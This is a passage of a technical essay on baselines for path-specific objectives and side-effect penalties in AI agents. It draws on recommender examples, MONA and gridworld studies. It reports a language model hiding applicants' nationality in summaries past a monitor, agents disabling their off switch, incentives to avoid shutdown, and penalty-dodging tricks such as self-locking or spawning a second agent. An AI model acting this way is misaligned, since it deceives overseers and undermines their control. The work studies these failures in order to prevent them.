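Sometimes a designer doesn't need to worry about which baseline to use. Suppose the total reward is a function of the action plus a function of the delicate state:

U(a, z) = f(a) + g(z)

Then for any two candidate actions a and b, and any baseline a₀,

E[U(a, Z(a₀))] − E[U(b, Z(a₀))] = E[f(a)] − E[f(b)]

The term in g is the same for both actions, so it cancels. No transmitted value is left on the right-hand side, and every baseline therefore ranks the actions in the same order. This corresponds to the result that a direct effect doesn't depend on the mediator's level when the action and the mediator don't interact.

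The reverse holds too. If the gap between any two actions is the same at every value of the delicate state, the reward must have this additive form. To see this, pick any action c and write

U(a, z) = [U(a, z) − U(c, z)] + U(c, z)

The bracket is a gap between two actions, so it depends only on a, and the last term depends only on z.

In the additive case, blocking the path can still change what the agent does. Suppose showing varied items earns 5, showing sensational items earns 4 and showing nothing earns 0. A user with narrow interests also pays 2 more for a subscription, whatever the program shows. An ordinary agent shows sensational items because they narrow the user's interests and so bring in 4 + 2 = 6. With the path blocked, the agent shows varied items under any baseline, because the extra 2 is added to all three actions or to none. The designer therefore has to block the path through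 interests but can use whichever baseline is easiest to compute.

Additivity is a stronger requirement than the designer needs. If one action is best at every value the delicate state could take, it is best under every baseline. A designer can therefore find the best action at each plausible value before choosing a baseline. In the original recommender, varied items beat sensational ones by 1 when interests are broad and lose by 7 when they are narrow, so the baseline matters. It probably matters for most recommenders, since their job is to match items to interests.

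### Why several steps need a simulator

For a single step, ordinary data can be enough, under the same conditions as for a natural direct effect. With more steps, it may not be, because of the robust state. Suppose today's items affect how loyal the user is, and loyal users both click more and see more items, which changes their interests. Only the clicks should count toward later rewards. Loyalty then plays the role of Z in Pearl's three-path graph. The clicks depend on its value after the candidate action and the interests on its value after the default action, but no one can observe both values for the same user. Statisticians call such a variable a recanting witness.

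One response is to replace one of the two values with one drawn at random from similar people, so that the effect can be estimated from data. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) compare this substitute with the original effect in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*. The two are equal if the outcome is linear and the variables on the two paths don't interact. In nonlinear simulations, where an effect could help some people and harm others, the substitute had the wrong sign in 5% to 43% of cases, depending on the scenario, and ranked the paths differently from the original in 15% to 56%. An agent that relied on the substitute could therefore count a harmful effect as a benefit.

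In a simulator, the designer can run the same user twice with the same random numbers, once for each action, and record both values of loyalty. Without a simulator, the designer has to assume how the two values are related.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate estimate of the transmitted value removes the control incentive, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the action. But an inaccurate estimate can still lead to the wrong action. Suppose the true probability of narrow interests under the baseline is 15% and the designer estimates it at 10%. The 1/8 threshold lies between these figures, so the recommender shows varied items when the intended objective favours sensational ones.

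### Cutting off future reward

A designer can also do without a transmitted value by removing later rewards from the objective altogether. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop this approach, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Their aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several actions into a strategy that earns a high reward but that its designer would not want. At each step, the agent picks the action that maximises

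rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s. The second is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. An ordinary agent uses its own expected future reward instead of approval.

Under this objective, an action still affects later states, but no path leads from those states to anything the agent maximises. By the graphical test for control incentives, the agent therefore has no control incentive on later states or later rewards. It does have one on the state that its action immediately produces, on the immediate reward and on the approval, so it might still try to mislead the overseer about what an action will lead to. Later states need no transmitted values because no equation in the objective uses them. In a path-specific objective, by contrast, later rewards still count and still depend on the delicate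 state.

MONA also doesn't require the designer to specify which parts of the world are delicate, but it removes useful planning along with harmful planning. A recommender with a path-specific objective can still work to win a user's loyalty over many steps. A MONA agent will do so only if the overseer's approval rewards the steps that lead there. It won't learn even an excellent strategy if the overseer can't see its benefits. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first thought was a blunder.

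The approval must also leave out the gains that the designer wants to exclude. Consider a two-day version of the recommender, in which the user's interests are broad today and today's items determine tomorrow's interests. An ordinary agent that shows sensational items on both days earns 4 + 9 = 13, while varied items on both days earn 5 + 5 = 10. A MONA agent without an approval term shows varied items today, because 5 is more than 4. (A path-specific objective leads to the same choice today under any baseline, because today's items and tomorrow's interests contribute separately to the total.) With approval added, the agent switches to sensational items if their approval exceeds that of varied items by more than 1. An overseer who bases approval only on a forecast of tomorrow's clicks would give sensational items 9 and varied items 5, so the agent would narrow the user's interests. To prevent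 this, the overseer has to judge today's items without crediting clicks that come from changed interests. The overseer therefore still has to choose a baseline, namely the interests that the forecast should assume for tomorrow.

One of the paper's theorems supports this. If the approval equals the future reward an optimal policy would collect, the MONA agent's policy is optimal for the ordinary objective. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues present this as proof that good approval can make up for short-sighted training. But the optimal policy is only as good as the reward function, and in the two-day example it shows sensational items. In a second theorem, if the approval equals the future reward an expert's policy would collect, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert.

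The paper sets out several ways to construct the approval, from the safest to the least safe. In the safest, overseers predict how they would complete the task themselves and approve actions that would help them do it. They can allow more strategies by predicting how useful an action would be if the agent continued from there. In the least safe, they let the agent finish in the real world and approve whatever led to a high reward, which turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues recommend that approval depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, and never on its observed results.

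Their loan experiment shows why. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, and a monitor did not notice. In one example, the summary described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model received the same rewards but did not learn to do this, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

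The researchers then replaced the approval with the result of a frozen model's final decision. The hidden signals came back because the model being trained learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model. Freezing the second model didn't help because its decision still depended on the summary. A path-specific objective would fail in the same way if its transmitted value broke the first condition.

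Good approval may also be hard to produce. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used another of the paper's test cases, a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by blocking a camera. With perfect approval, the agent did the intended task 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect approval with simple classifiers trained on examples of the agent's behaviour, Heath observed no cheating in the best run, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. The runs were short, at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat.

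## Doing nothing as the baseline, and when the comparison starts

In the recommender example, the agent chose varied items when its baseline was to show the user nothing, because the user's interests stayed broad under that baseline. Doing nothing is an appealing baseline for other agents too, because it requires no opinion about what the agent should do and seems to separate what the agent causes from what would have happened anyway. But the designer still has to decide what doing nothing means for the agent and when the inaction starts.

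Most work on these questions comes from research on side effects, in which a designer penalises an agent for changing the world more than its task requires. Only part of this work applies to path-specific objectives.

### Three meanings of doing nothing

"The agent does nothing" can mean that nobody ever deployed it, that somebody switches it off for one step, or that it takes a no-op, an action its designers have labelled as doing nothing. These can lead to quite different worlds:

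| | Recommender | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Never deployed | People find posts some other way | The car stays in the garage |
| Switched off for a step | The page fails to load | The car rolls on with nobody steering |
| No-op | The page loads without posts | The car holds its speed and steering angle |

An early proposal for low-impact AI, by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, used the world in which nobody ever turns the system on as its baseline. Later researchers mostly replaced this with a series of no-ops. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that the two differ because an agent can influence the world just by being there. For example, staff may stop checking a machine if they believe a program is watching it. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna,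 Orseau and colleagues (2018) assume a no-op that has the same effect as turning the agent off for that step. For an agent that writes text, Naiff and Goel (2023) suggest an empty string in *Low-impact agency*. But a person who gets an empty reply from a program is in a different position from someone who had no program to ask and phoned a friend.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, separate these meanings mathematically. They start with a standard model of an agent's environment, which has one table of transition probabilities for each action, and add a table for the world without the agent. They define the baseline value as the expected value of that world under the designer's preferences, and count any result below it as detrimental.

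In their toy example, people on a grid gradually move the state towards what they want, and the baseline value is about 7.8. Of this, 4.1 comes from the state that exists when the agent becomes available, and 3.7 from improvements people would go on to make without it. An agent that did nothing at every step, by always choosing the action "stay", would hold the state still. The value would then be only 4.1, leaving people much worse off than if nobody had deployed the agent.

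The right meaning of "doing nothing" depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to launch a recommender should compare launching it with never launching it. An agent choosing its next action needs to compare that action with a default it could take now.

### Where doing nothing is dangerous or has no single result

A cleaning robot can usually stop at any moment without doing harm, but Lindner and colleagues note that a car on a motorway would probably crash if its program did nothing. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't always help, because the program may have taken over from a human driver when the car was already moving.

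When doing nothing is dangerous, using it as the baseline distorts a side-effects penalty in two ways. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, warn that a driving program may rate letting go of the wheel as the least disruptive action. The baseline can also hide smaller harms. Krakovna and colleagues observe that doing nothing at any point on a winding road leads to a crash, so a program would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

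Suppose the designer of a driverless taxi blocks the path through the passengers' nerves, so that the taxi gains nothing by frightening or soothing them into accepting a route. If the baseline is a no-op, which leads to a crash, the path-specific objective is calculated as if the passengers were as nervous as people who had just been in that crash. The taxi then picks a route and a speed to suit passengers in that state.

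In other environments, doing nothing has no single result. Wainwright and Eckersley built their test world, SafeLife, on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die depending on their neighbours. Some levels also contain cells that create new life at random. Even without randomness, a small uncertainty about the starting state can lead to very different outcomes later. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore use a spread of states as the baseline:

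1. Run the level without the agent for as long as the agent's episode lasted.
2. Record the next 1,000 states.
3. Record 1,000 states after the end of the agent's episode in the same way.
4. Compare how often each type of cell occupies each place in the two sets.

In random levels, two runs without any agent still differ by roughly 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of states, so reducing it to 1% would take about 100,000 states. Wainwright and Eckersley use the method to test agents at the end of an episode and leave open which baseline is best for training.

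A penalty based on a single predicted course of events does badly in chaotic worlds. If crossing a room eventually changes the weather, almost every action looks like a huge departure from the baseline. Lindner and colleagues explain that the agent will then do nothing, unless the designer makes the penalty so weak that it no longer prevents real harm. Better prediction makes the problem worse, because the agent foresees more of the differences. Lindner and colleagues are most concerned with worlds where ordinary actions such as moving have chaotic effects. If only rare actions such as firing a weapon have them, discouraging those actions barely limits what the agent can do.

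One remedy, which Lindner and colleagues take from Armstrong and Levinstein, is to compare each state's probability given the agent's actions with its probability given the baseline, averaging over disturbances that the agent didn't cause. Moving across a room may change which day it rains without changing how likely rain is.

Chaos is less of a problem for path-specific objectives because they don't penalize differences between the actual and baseline worlds. But they require the full distribution of baseline values. In the recommender example, a one-in-eight chance of narrow interests was enough to change the agent's choice.

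### A safe default fixed in advance

If doing nothing is unsafe or unclear, the designer can name a specific action to serve as the baseline. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes this for agents that send emails, make payments or change databases. The idea is to insure each action separately. Before the agent acts, the system works out a charge, or toll, by comparing the action with a safe default. The default is the least committing action that still serves the same intention:

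| Intended action | Safe default |
|---|---|
| Send an email | Save a draft |
| Execute a trade | Make a paper trade |
| Pay an invoice | Draft the payment for approval |
| Delete a database table | Log the proposed change |

Write L(a) for the eventual loss if the agent takes action a and then follows a fixed policy, and ρ for a measure that turns an uncertain loss into a single figure. The toll is

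toll(a) = ρ(L(a)) − ρ(L(a₀))

where a₀ is the safe default. A negative toll counts as zero, so the agent earns nothing for reducing risk. If the toll might exceed what remains of the agent's budget, the system blocks the action, takes the safe default in its place or asks a human.

A contract fixes the defaults in advance so that the operator can't look at the toll and then pick whichever default makes it smallest. Suppose paying an invoice carries a risk of 100 and the default, drafting the payment, carries a risk of 10, so the toll is 90. An operator who saw this figure first might claim that the natural default was to pay half the invoice at once, with a risk of 60, which would cut the toll to 40. *Insuring Every Action* (2026), the companion paper, sorts actions into seven classes with one fixed default each. An action's class depends on its specification, not the tool's name, so renaming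 a tool doesn't change the default.

Path-specific objectives need the same rule. An operator who wanted a recommender to show sensational items could achieve this by making them the baseline, and could still truthfully say that the agent had no control incentive on its users' interests.

Chen says the toll has no single correct value, since it depends on the default, the later policy, the risk measure, the set of actions that share a budget and the models of the world under consideration. Chen also doesn't claim that tolls always improve outcomes, because an agent with no less risky way to do its task may just refuse to do it. Another weakness is that the default is the least committing action, which isn't always the least harmful. For example, an agent responsible for sending flood warnings endangers people if it only saves a warning as a draft.

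### Penalising a distance and blocking a path

Research on side effects uses the baseline differently from a path-specific objective. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues give, the agent's total reward at each step is

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world and s′ is the baseline state. The function d measures how far s is from s′, and the designer chooses the weight β. With a suitable weight, an agent crossing a room will walk around a vase, because breaking it would save only a few steps. The agent will still break eggs if its task is to make an omelette, since the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty.

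The penalty reduces the agent's reward for changing the world, whereas a path-specific objective removes the gain from changing it. In the recommender example, suppose the baseline is to show nothing, and the penalty is β if the user's interests end up different from what they would be under the baseline. Sensational items then earn 9 − β and varied items earn 5, so the agent shows varied items only if β is more than 4. With the same baseline, the path-specific objective leads the agent to show varied items without any weight to tune.

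Unlike a path-specific objective, the penalty also gives the agent a reason to make the actual world resemble the baseline. This difference determines which lessons about the penalty's baseline also apply to a path-specific objective.

### Three moments to start from

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. This works if only the agent changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues describe a case where it fails, a sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent has to walk to another part of the room, and knocking the dish off the belt on the way doesn't change the number of steps. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent takes the dish away to avoid the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. A recommender with such a penalty would have a reason to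 stop a teenager's tastes from changing with age.

The initial inaction baseline removes this incentive. It is the world as it would be by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so there is nothing to penalise.

A different problem arises when the agent's task is to change what would otherwise happen. In another of the paper's examples, a vase is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. Its best plan is to take the vase off the belt, collect the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, which is called offsetting. Lindner and colleagues attribute this to designers usually rewarding the event that marks the task as done, here the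 removal of the vase, and forgetting to reward the consequences that made the task worthwhile.

The stepwise inaction baseline starts the comparison later. It is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent is then penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, at the same time as it gets the reward. From the next step on, the baseline includes an intact vase, so putting the vase back on the belt would bring a new penalty.

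In its simplest form, this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the baseline also includes the broken vase. The usual fix is to use inaction rollouts, in which the designer simulates the world forward from both the actual state and the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing, and compares the two runs.

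Krakovna and colleagues compare the rollouts at every future step, giving less weight to later ones. Write Vₖ for the value of the state k steps ahead and γ for a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value of a rollout is

(1 − γ)(V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

Suppose a state is worth 1 while somebody can still save the vase and 0 once it has broken. If the agent leaves the vase on the floor, the rollout is worth 1. If the agent puts it on a belt and it falls off two steps later, the rollout is worth (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ². The difference is γ², or 0.81 when γ is 0.9. If the vase took 20 steps to fall, the difference would be only 0.12. Rollouts capture delayed effects, but the discount can give distant harms little weight. An earlier version by Alexander Turner and colleagues compares the rollouts at a single future step, which is simpler but leaves out anything that happens later.

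Lindner and colleagues object that in these rollouts the agent can never finish what it has started. If it jumps, it then falls in the rollout without preparing to land, so a safe jump looks like an accident. They suggest letting the agent follow a different policy in the rollout, such as its current one.

### The gridworld tests of 2018

Krakovna and colleagues tested these predictions in small grid worlds. They combined each baseline with three ways to measure the departure from it:

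- **Unreachability** is how hard it is to get from the actual state back to the baseline state.
- **Relative reachability** is how much less easily the agent can reach other states than it could from the baseline, averaged over all states.
- **Attainable utility** is how much the agent's ability to earn a variety of other rewards has changed.

The agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less during the first 9,000. For each penalty and each world, the researchers tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that worked best. They judged this by a performance score that the agent couldn't see, where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the unwanted one, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. These are the scores for relative reachability in the version where states that take longer to reach count for less:

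| World | Unwanted behaviour | No penalty | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish off the belt | 0.8 | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Vase | Puts the vase back on the belt | 0.98 | high | 0 | high |
| Box | Pushes a box into a corner | 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

A score of 0 with a penalty means that none of the eight weights prevented the unwanted behaviour. In the first two worlds, an agent with the wrong baseline did worse than one with no penalty. In the sushi world, even a weak penalty had this effect, because the agent could take the dish without any extra steps.

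The box world tests the measure of departure more than the baseline. The agent has to push a box to reach its goal, and a slightly longer route avoids trapping the box in a corner. Neither way of pushing the box is fully reversible, so the unreachability measure gives both the maximum penalty. Unreachability scored 0 in this world with every baseline. With the starting-state baseline, it avoided interference in the sushi world, but only because the agent couldn't restore the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and didn't affect the agent's choices.

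Offsetting also depended on the measure. With the initial inaction baseline, the agent did not offset when relative reachability counted only irreversible losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent received no penalty for it and had nothing to offset. A designer who also wants to penalise reversible changes can't use this solution.

A further test gave the agent a chance to disable its off switch. With the starting-state baseline, the agent left the switch alone under every version of the penalty. With the initial inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses of reachability or attainable utility, but not if it also counted gains. This is probably because an agent that stays on has more options than one that is switched off, and a penalty that counts only losses ignores those extra options. However, counting gains also discourages the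 agent from making improvements.

These experiments are good evidence about incentives in small worlds, but the conditions favoured the penalties. The agent had a perfect model of what would happen after a no-op, and its program tracked reachability between all pairs of states, which is impossible in larger worlds.

### Closing the door and stopping at the light

The stepwise inaction baseline performed well in all three worlds when paired with a suitable measure, but it removes every incentive to offset, including the useful ones. The experiments didn't test for this flaw.

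Lindner and colleagues discuss an example from later work by Krakovna. An agent opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout is computed as if the agent does nothing afterwards. It receives this penalty whether or not it then closes the door, so it has no reason to close it.

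A driving example is more alarming. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and then keeps moving at the same speed unless it brakes. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. Suppose the penalty for the pedestrian's death is 100, counted once. When the car accelerates, the rollout has it coasting through the light and killing the pedestrian, so the agent pays 100 at once. Its total penalty then depends on the baseline and on the measure:

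| Baseline and measure | Coasts through the light | Brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, any change counts | 100 | 200 |
| Stepwise inaction, only losses count | 100 | 100 |
| Initial inaction | 100 | 0 |

Once the car is moving, the pedestrian's death is the default outcome. If the penalty counts any change, saving the pedestrian adds another 100 to it. If the penalty counts only losses, braking neither adds to it nor reduces it, so a small reward for arriving sooner is enough to make the agent drive on. Under the initial inaction baseline, the car never left and the pedestrian is alive, so the agent has a reason to brake.

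So a designer who wants the agent to undo its harmful delayed effects needs a baseline that allows offsetting, but the same baseline also lets the agent put the vase back on the belt. The cases differ because keeping the vase intact is the purpose of the task, while the open door and the moving car are means to a further goal.

One proposed repair, as Lindner and colleagues report, is to use the initial inaction baseline and let the task reward prevent the bad kind of offsetting. The designer rewards every state in which the task is complete, instead of only the moment of completion. An agent that earns a reward for each step the vase is safe will lose it by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

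1. The states that follow completion may have side effects of their own. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough for the agent to ignore them.
2. Many tasks have no point at which they are complete. A trading program, for example, earns rewards all the time.
3. The agent keeps earning after it has finished, so it has an incentive to prevent anyone from shutting it down.

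The third objection is hard to avoid because the condition that prevents offsetting also gives the agent an incentive to avoid shutdown. Suppose the agent earns w for each step the vase is safe and incurs a penalty of p for each step the world differs from the baseline. If it puts the vase back, both stop, so it leaves the vase alone only if w is greater than p. But then each further step is worth w − p to the agent, and if shutdown ends both the reward and the penalty, it loses that amount for every step it misses.

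Another option is to restart the initial inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. The agent that saved the vase would then compare the world with one where the vase is already off the belt. The shopper would still have a reason to close the door, because it opens the door before it has earned anything. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real progress. If the shopper earned a small reward for each step towards the shop, the baseline would restart with the door open. The designer also needs rollouts at each restart, so that delayed effects don't become part of the new baseline.

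Naiff and Goel consider a compromise. The agent chooses a plan for a fixed number of steps and compares it with doing nothing over the same period. It then has a reason to close the door within the period, but not to undo what it did long ago. They think long-term offsetting is more dangerous because other people may have made decisions based on the change. An agent that built a road ten years ago shouldn't tear it up after people have built houses along it. The agent may still do some bad offsetting within the period, and the comparison leaves out harm that appears later.

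Lindner and colleagues would prefer a baseline that treats the two kinds of offsetting differently, and suggest using a causal graph. If the task has a goal state, the arrows out of that state show what it directly affects. The agent would have to leave those variables alone but could undo its other effects. In the vase example, the graph would protect the intact vase. The researchers leave tasks without a goal state as an open problem.

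### Paying to lose an option

Penalties that measure what an agent is able to do have another weakness. The agent can lower its penalty by restricting its own future choices, even ones it would never have made.

Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 8 for taking a parcel to the far end of a warehouse. At each step, the designer penalises any change in how easily the robot could reach a paint store along the route, compared with standing still for that step. This ease is 4 at the start, rises to 9 as the robot passes the store and falls back to 4 by the end. The robot loses 5 for the rise and 5 for the fall, so the delivery scores 8 − 10 = −2, and the robot stays where it is.

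Now suppose the robot can lock itself out of the paint store for good. This reduces its ease of access from 4 to 0, for a penalty of 4 points. Walking past the store then changes nothing, so the delivery is worth 8 − 4 = 4 points. The robot would give up anything less than 4 points to be able to use the lock, even though it never intended to enter the store and the lock changes only what it could have done.

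An agent that will pay now to limit its own later choices is dynamically inconsistent, because its present preferences conflict with its later ones. Outside special cases such as games against other agents, this is a sign of a flaw in the objective. Whoever controlled the lock could charge the robot for using it, and the robot would pay without becoming any safer.

The other two baselines have the same weakness in a slightly different form. Both compare the robot with one that has stayed at the start, where its ease of access is 4. The robot would then have a reason to use a device that kept its ease of access at exactly 4 wherever it went. If the designer's model includes the lock as part of the state of the world, the robot's preferences become formally consistent, but it still has the same reason to use the lock. Such restrictions can be welcome, for instance if a robot gives up dangerous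 abilities it doesn't need, but the robot chooses them to reduce its penalty, whether or not they make anyone safer.

According to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, an agent with the stepwise inaction baseline can also defeat any impact penalty by creating a second agent to act for it.

### Which lessons apply to transmitted values

A path-specific agent has no incentive to interfere or offset by changing the delicate state, whichever baseline its designer uses. Both behaviours move the actual state towards the baseline, and the agent's objective does not depend on the actual state. For the same reason, the agent has no incentive to repair damage. A recommender that has accidentally narrowed a user's interests gains nothing by broadening them again, and it is not penalised for narrowing them, whether the effect is immediate or delayed.

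The starting point still matters, because it determines which past changes the transmitted values include. Suppose a user's interests were broad when the program started and are narrow now. Either the program's earlier posts narrowed them, or the user's friends did. Suppose also that interests stay narrow once they have become so. If the program now considers what to show next, it will use these interests:

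| What narrowed the interests | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's earlier posts | Broad | Broad | Narrow |
| The user's friends | Broad | Narrow | Narrow |

The starting-state baseline leaves out every change since the start, including changes the program didn't cause. Only the initial inaction baseline separates the program's influence from everyone else's. The stepwise baseline includes the program's past influence, so an accidental change can become permanent. The objective Farquhar and colleagues define is stepwise because it blocks only the paths from the present step onward.

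The initial inaction baseline also has drawbacks. The designer has to simulate a user who has never seen the program's posts, and errors in the simulation can build up over months or years. The simulated user also grows less like the real one. If the program's posts have narrowed a user's interests, the agent will choose varied items and expect to earn 5, but the real user will provide only 2. This baseline is the better choice if the designer mainly wants to exclude the program's own past influence and has a good model of users the program hasn't influenced, such as one based on people who never used it. Without such a model, the stepwise baseline is easier to compute, but someone should check regularly whether the delicate state has been drifting.

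### What recent work uses

Recent proposals for judging one action at a time mostly compare it with a default in the current situation. Chen's safe default is one case. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, also assign a baseline action to each state, such as deferring to someone else or doing nothing. Several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple rules, score each candidate action a and the baseline action a₀ in state s. The penalty adds up the differences between their scores:

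Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The agent picks the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own score for the action and λ sets how cautious it must be. With a large enough λ, it always takes the baseline action, so the method is only as safe as that action. The overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do, since any departure from their score for the baseline counts toward the penalty Δ.

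Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, chose the stepwise inaction baseline because it doesn't penalise the same action repeatedly and gives doing nothing a penalty of zero. Their test is based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, breaks a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. An agent in a grid world has to reach a goal quickly and can smash vats that stand in its way. Its penalty is how much an action reduces, on average, its ability to earn a set of randomly generated rewards, compared with doing nothing.

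In a level with an empty vat, the penalty increased the share of vats left intact from 3.8% to 99.5%. In a similar level with a person trapped in the vat, an agent without the penalty rescued the person 98.7% of the time, because it smashed the vat to take a shortcut. With the penalty, the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. The agent was penalized for breaking the vat but not for leaving the person inside, because the person stays trapped if the agent does nothing. Tong and colleagues then added a reward for improving the trapped person's situation, again compared with doing nothing, and the rescue rate rose to 99.8%.

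## Using a trusted policy, a forecast or a frozen value

After choosing when the comparison starts, the designer still needs a value for the delicate state at every later step. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get one: simulate a default policy that the designer trusts, apply a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, or record the state and hold it at that value. Below, sₜ and zₜ are the robust and delicate states now, z̄ is the transmitted value n steps ahead, and "~" means "is a random draw from".

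| Baseline | Transmitted value | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | z̄ ~ p(zₜ₊ₙ given sₜ, zₜ and π̄) | A default policy π̄ and a simulator of both states |
| State | z̄ ~ p̂(zₜ₊ₙ given sₜ and zₜ) | A forecasting rule p̂ |
| Fixed state | z̄ = z₀ or zₜ | A record of the delicate state |

For a policy baseline, the designer starts the simulator in the current state, lets the default policy choose an action, moves both states forward one step and repeats this n times. Each run produces one possible delicate state. To get the probability of a particular one, the designer adds up the probabilities of all the runs that end in it, and the probability of a run is the product, over i = 0 to n − 1, of

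π̄(aₜ₊ᵢ given sₜ₊ᵢ, zₜ₊ᵢ) × p(sₜ₊ᵢ₊₁, zₜ₊ᵢ₊₁ given sₜ₊ᵢ, zₜ₊ᵢ, aₜ₊ᵢ)

Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled of the three methods, provided that the designer can simulate the whole system well. This is hard because small errors build up. In the earlier recommender example, the agent switched to sensational items once the chance of narrow interests passed 1/8. Suppose users' interests would stay broad under the default policy, but at each step the simulator wrongly narrows the interests of 2% of the users who still have broad ones. After seven steps, it has narrowed the interests of 13% of users, enough to change the agent's choice. The designer may also be unable to detect the error, since often nobody has ever run the default policy on real users.

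A state baseline forecasts the delicate state directly, without first specifying a policy, for example from records of how people's tastes change with age. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as a special case of the policy baseline, since averaging over the actions of a default policy gives a rule for how the delicate state changes. A designer who writes the rule first may not notice which policy it implies. In one simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, the rule slightly strengthens each user's preference for their favourite topic at every step. Users in that simulation grow more interested in whatever they see, so the rule implies a policy that keeps showing them their favourite topic.

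Forecasts can also miss links between the delicate state and the rest of the user's life. Exams may change a student's tastes and leave her less time to browse. A simulator can include the exams in both the baseline and candidate runs, but a separate forecast of her tastes may assume an ordinary month while the rest of the calculation assumes exams.

The fixed-state baseline needs no model of change, so it suits a delicate state that the designer can record and expects to change little. But a person's beliefs are hard to observe, and the record may be only a survey or a click history. The designer also has to decide when to record the state. Farquhar and colleagues suggest the initial state z₀ in their text, but their formula uses the current state zₜ. The two differ as the starting-state and stepwise baselines do, because only zₜ includes the agent's past influence.

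### Ten steps of drift

Suppose a user is learning the guitar. At the start she clicks on a beginners' lesson with probability 0.8 and on a concert recording with probability 0.2. As she improves, her interest in lessons falls by a fifth of its remaining distance from 0.2 at each step, and her interest in concerts rises by the same amount. The program's choices have no effect on this. After n steps, the probability that she clicks on a lesson is

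zₙ = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8ⁿ

| Step | Frozen at the start | Correct forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

The program shows one item at each step from 1 to 10. With the frozen value, it shows lessons every time and predicts 8 clicks but gets about 4.1. With the correct forecast, it switches to concerts at step 4, when her interest in lessons falls below one half, and gets 6.4 clicks. The two baselines lead to the same choices for the first three steps, even though the frozen value is wrong by 0.29 by the third step.

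A poor forecast can still beat a frozen value. If the designer thinks her interest changes by a tenth of the remaining distance at each step instead of a fifth, the program switches at step 7 and gets 5.8 clicks. A forecast that she will grow fonder of lessons does no better than the frozen value, because the program never switches.

Refreshing the frozen value at every step nearly closes the gap. The program uses her interests from one step earlier, switches at step 5 and gets 6.3 clicks. This works only if the program can change its choice along the way. If it has to pay now for a ten-part series, it uses the latest recorded value, 0.8, and buys lessons, which bring 4.1 clicks, whereas concerts would have brought 5.9.

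### When the frozen value is what a person wants

The frozen value is sometimes the very standard by which the designer judges the agent. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should satisfy. Write θ for the person's preferences and R(θ) for how well they rate what happens at a step. Two of the eight objectives they compare correspond to baselines in this section:

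Initial reward: the sum over steps of R(θ₀)

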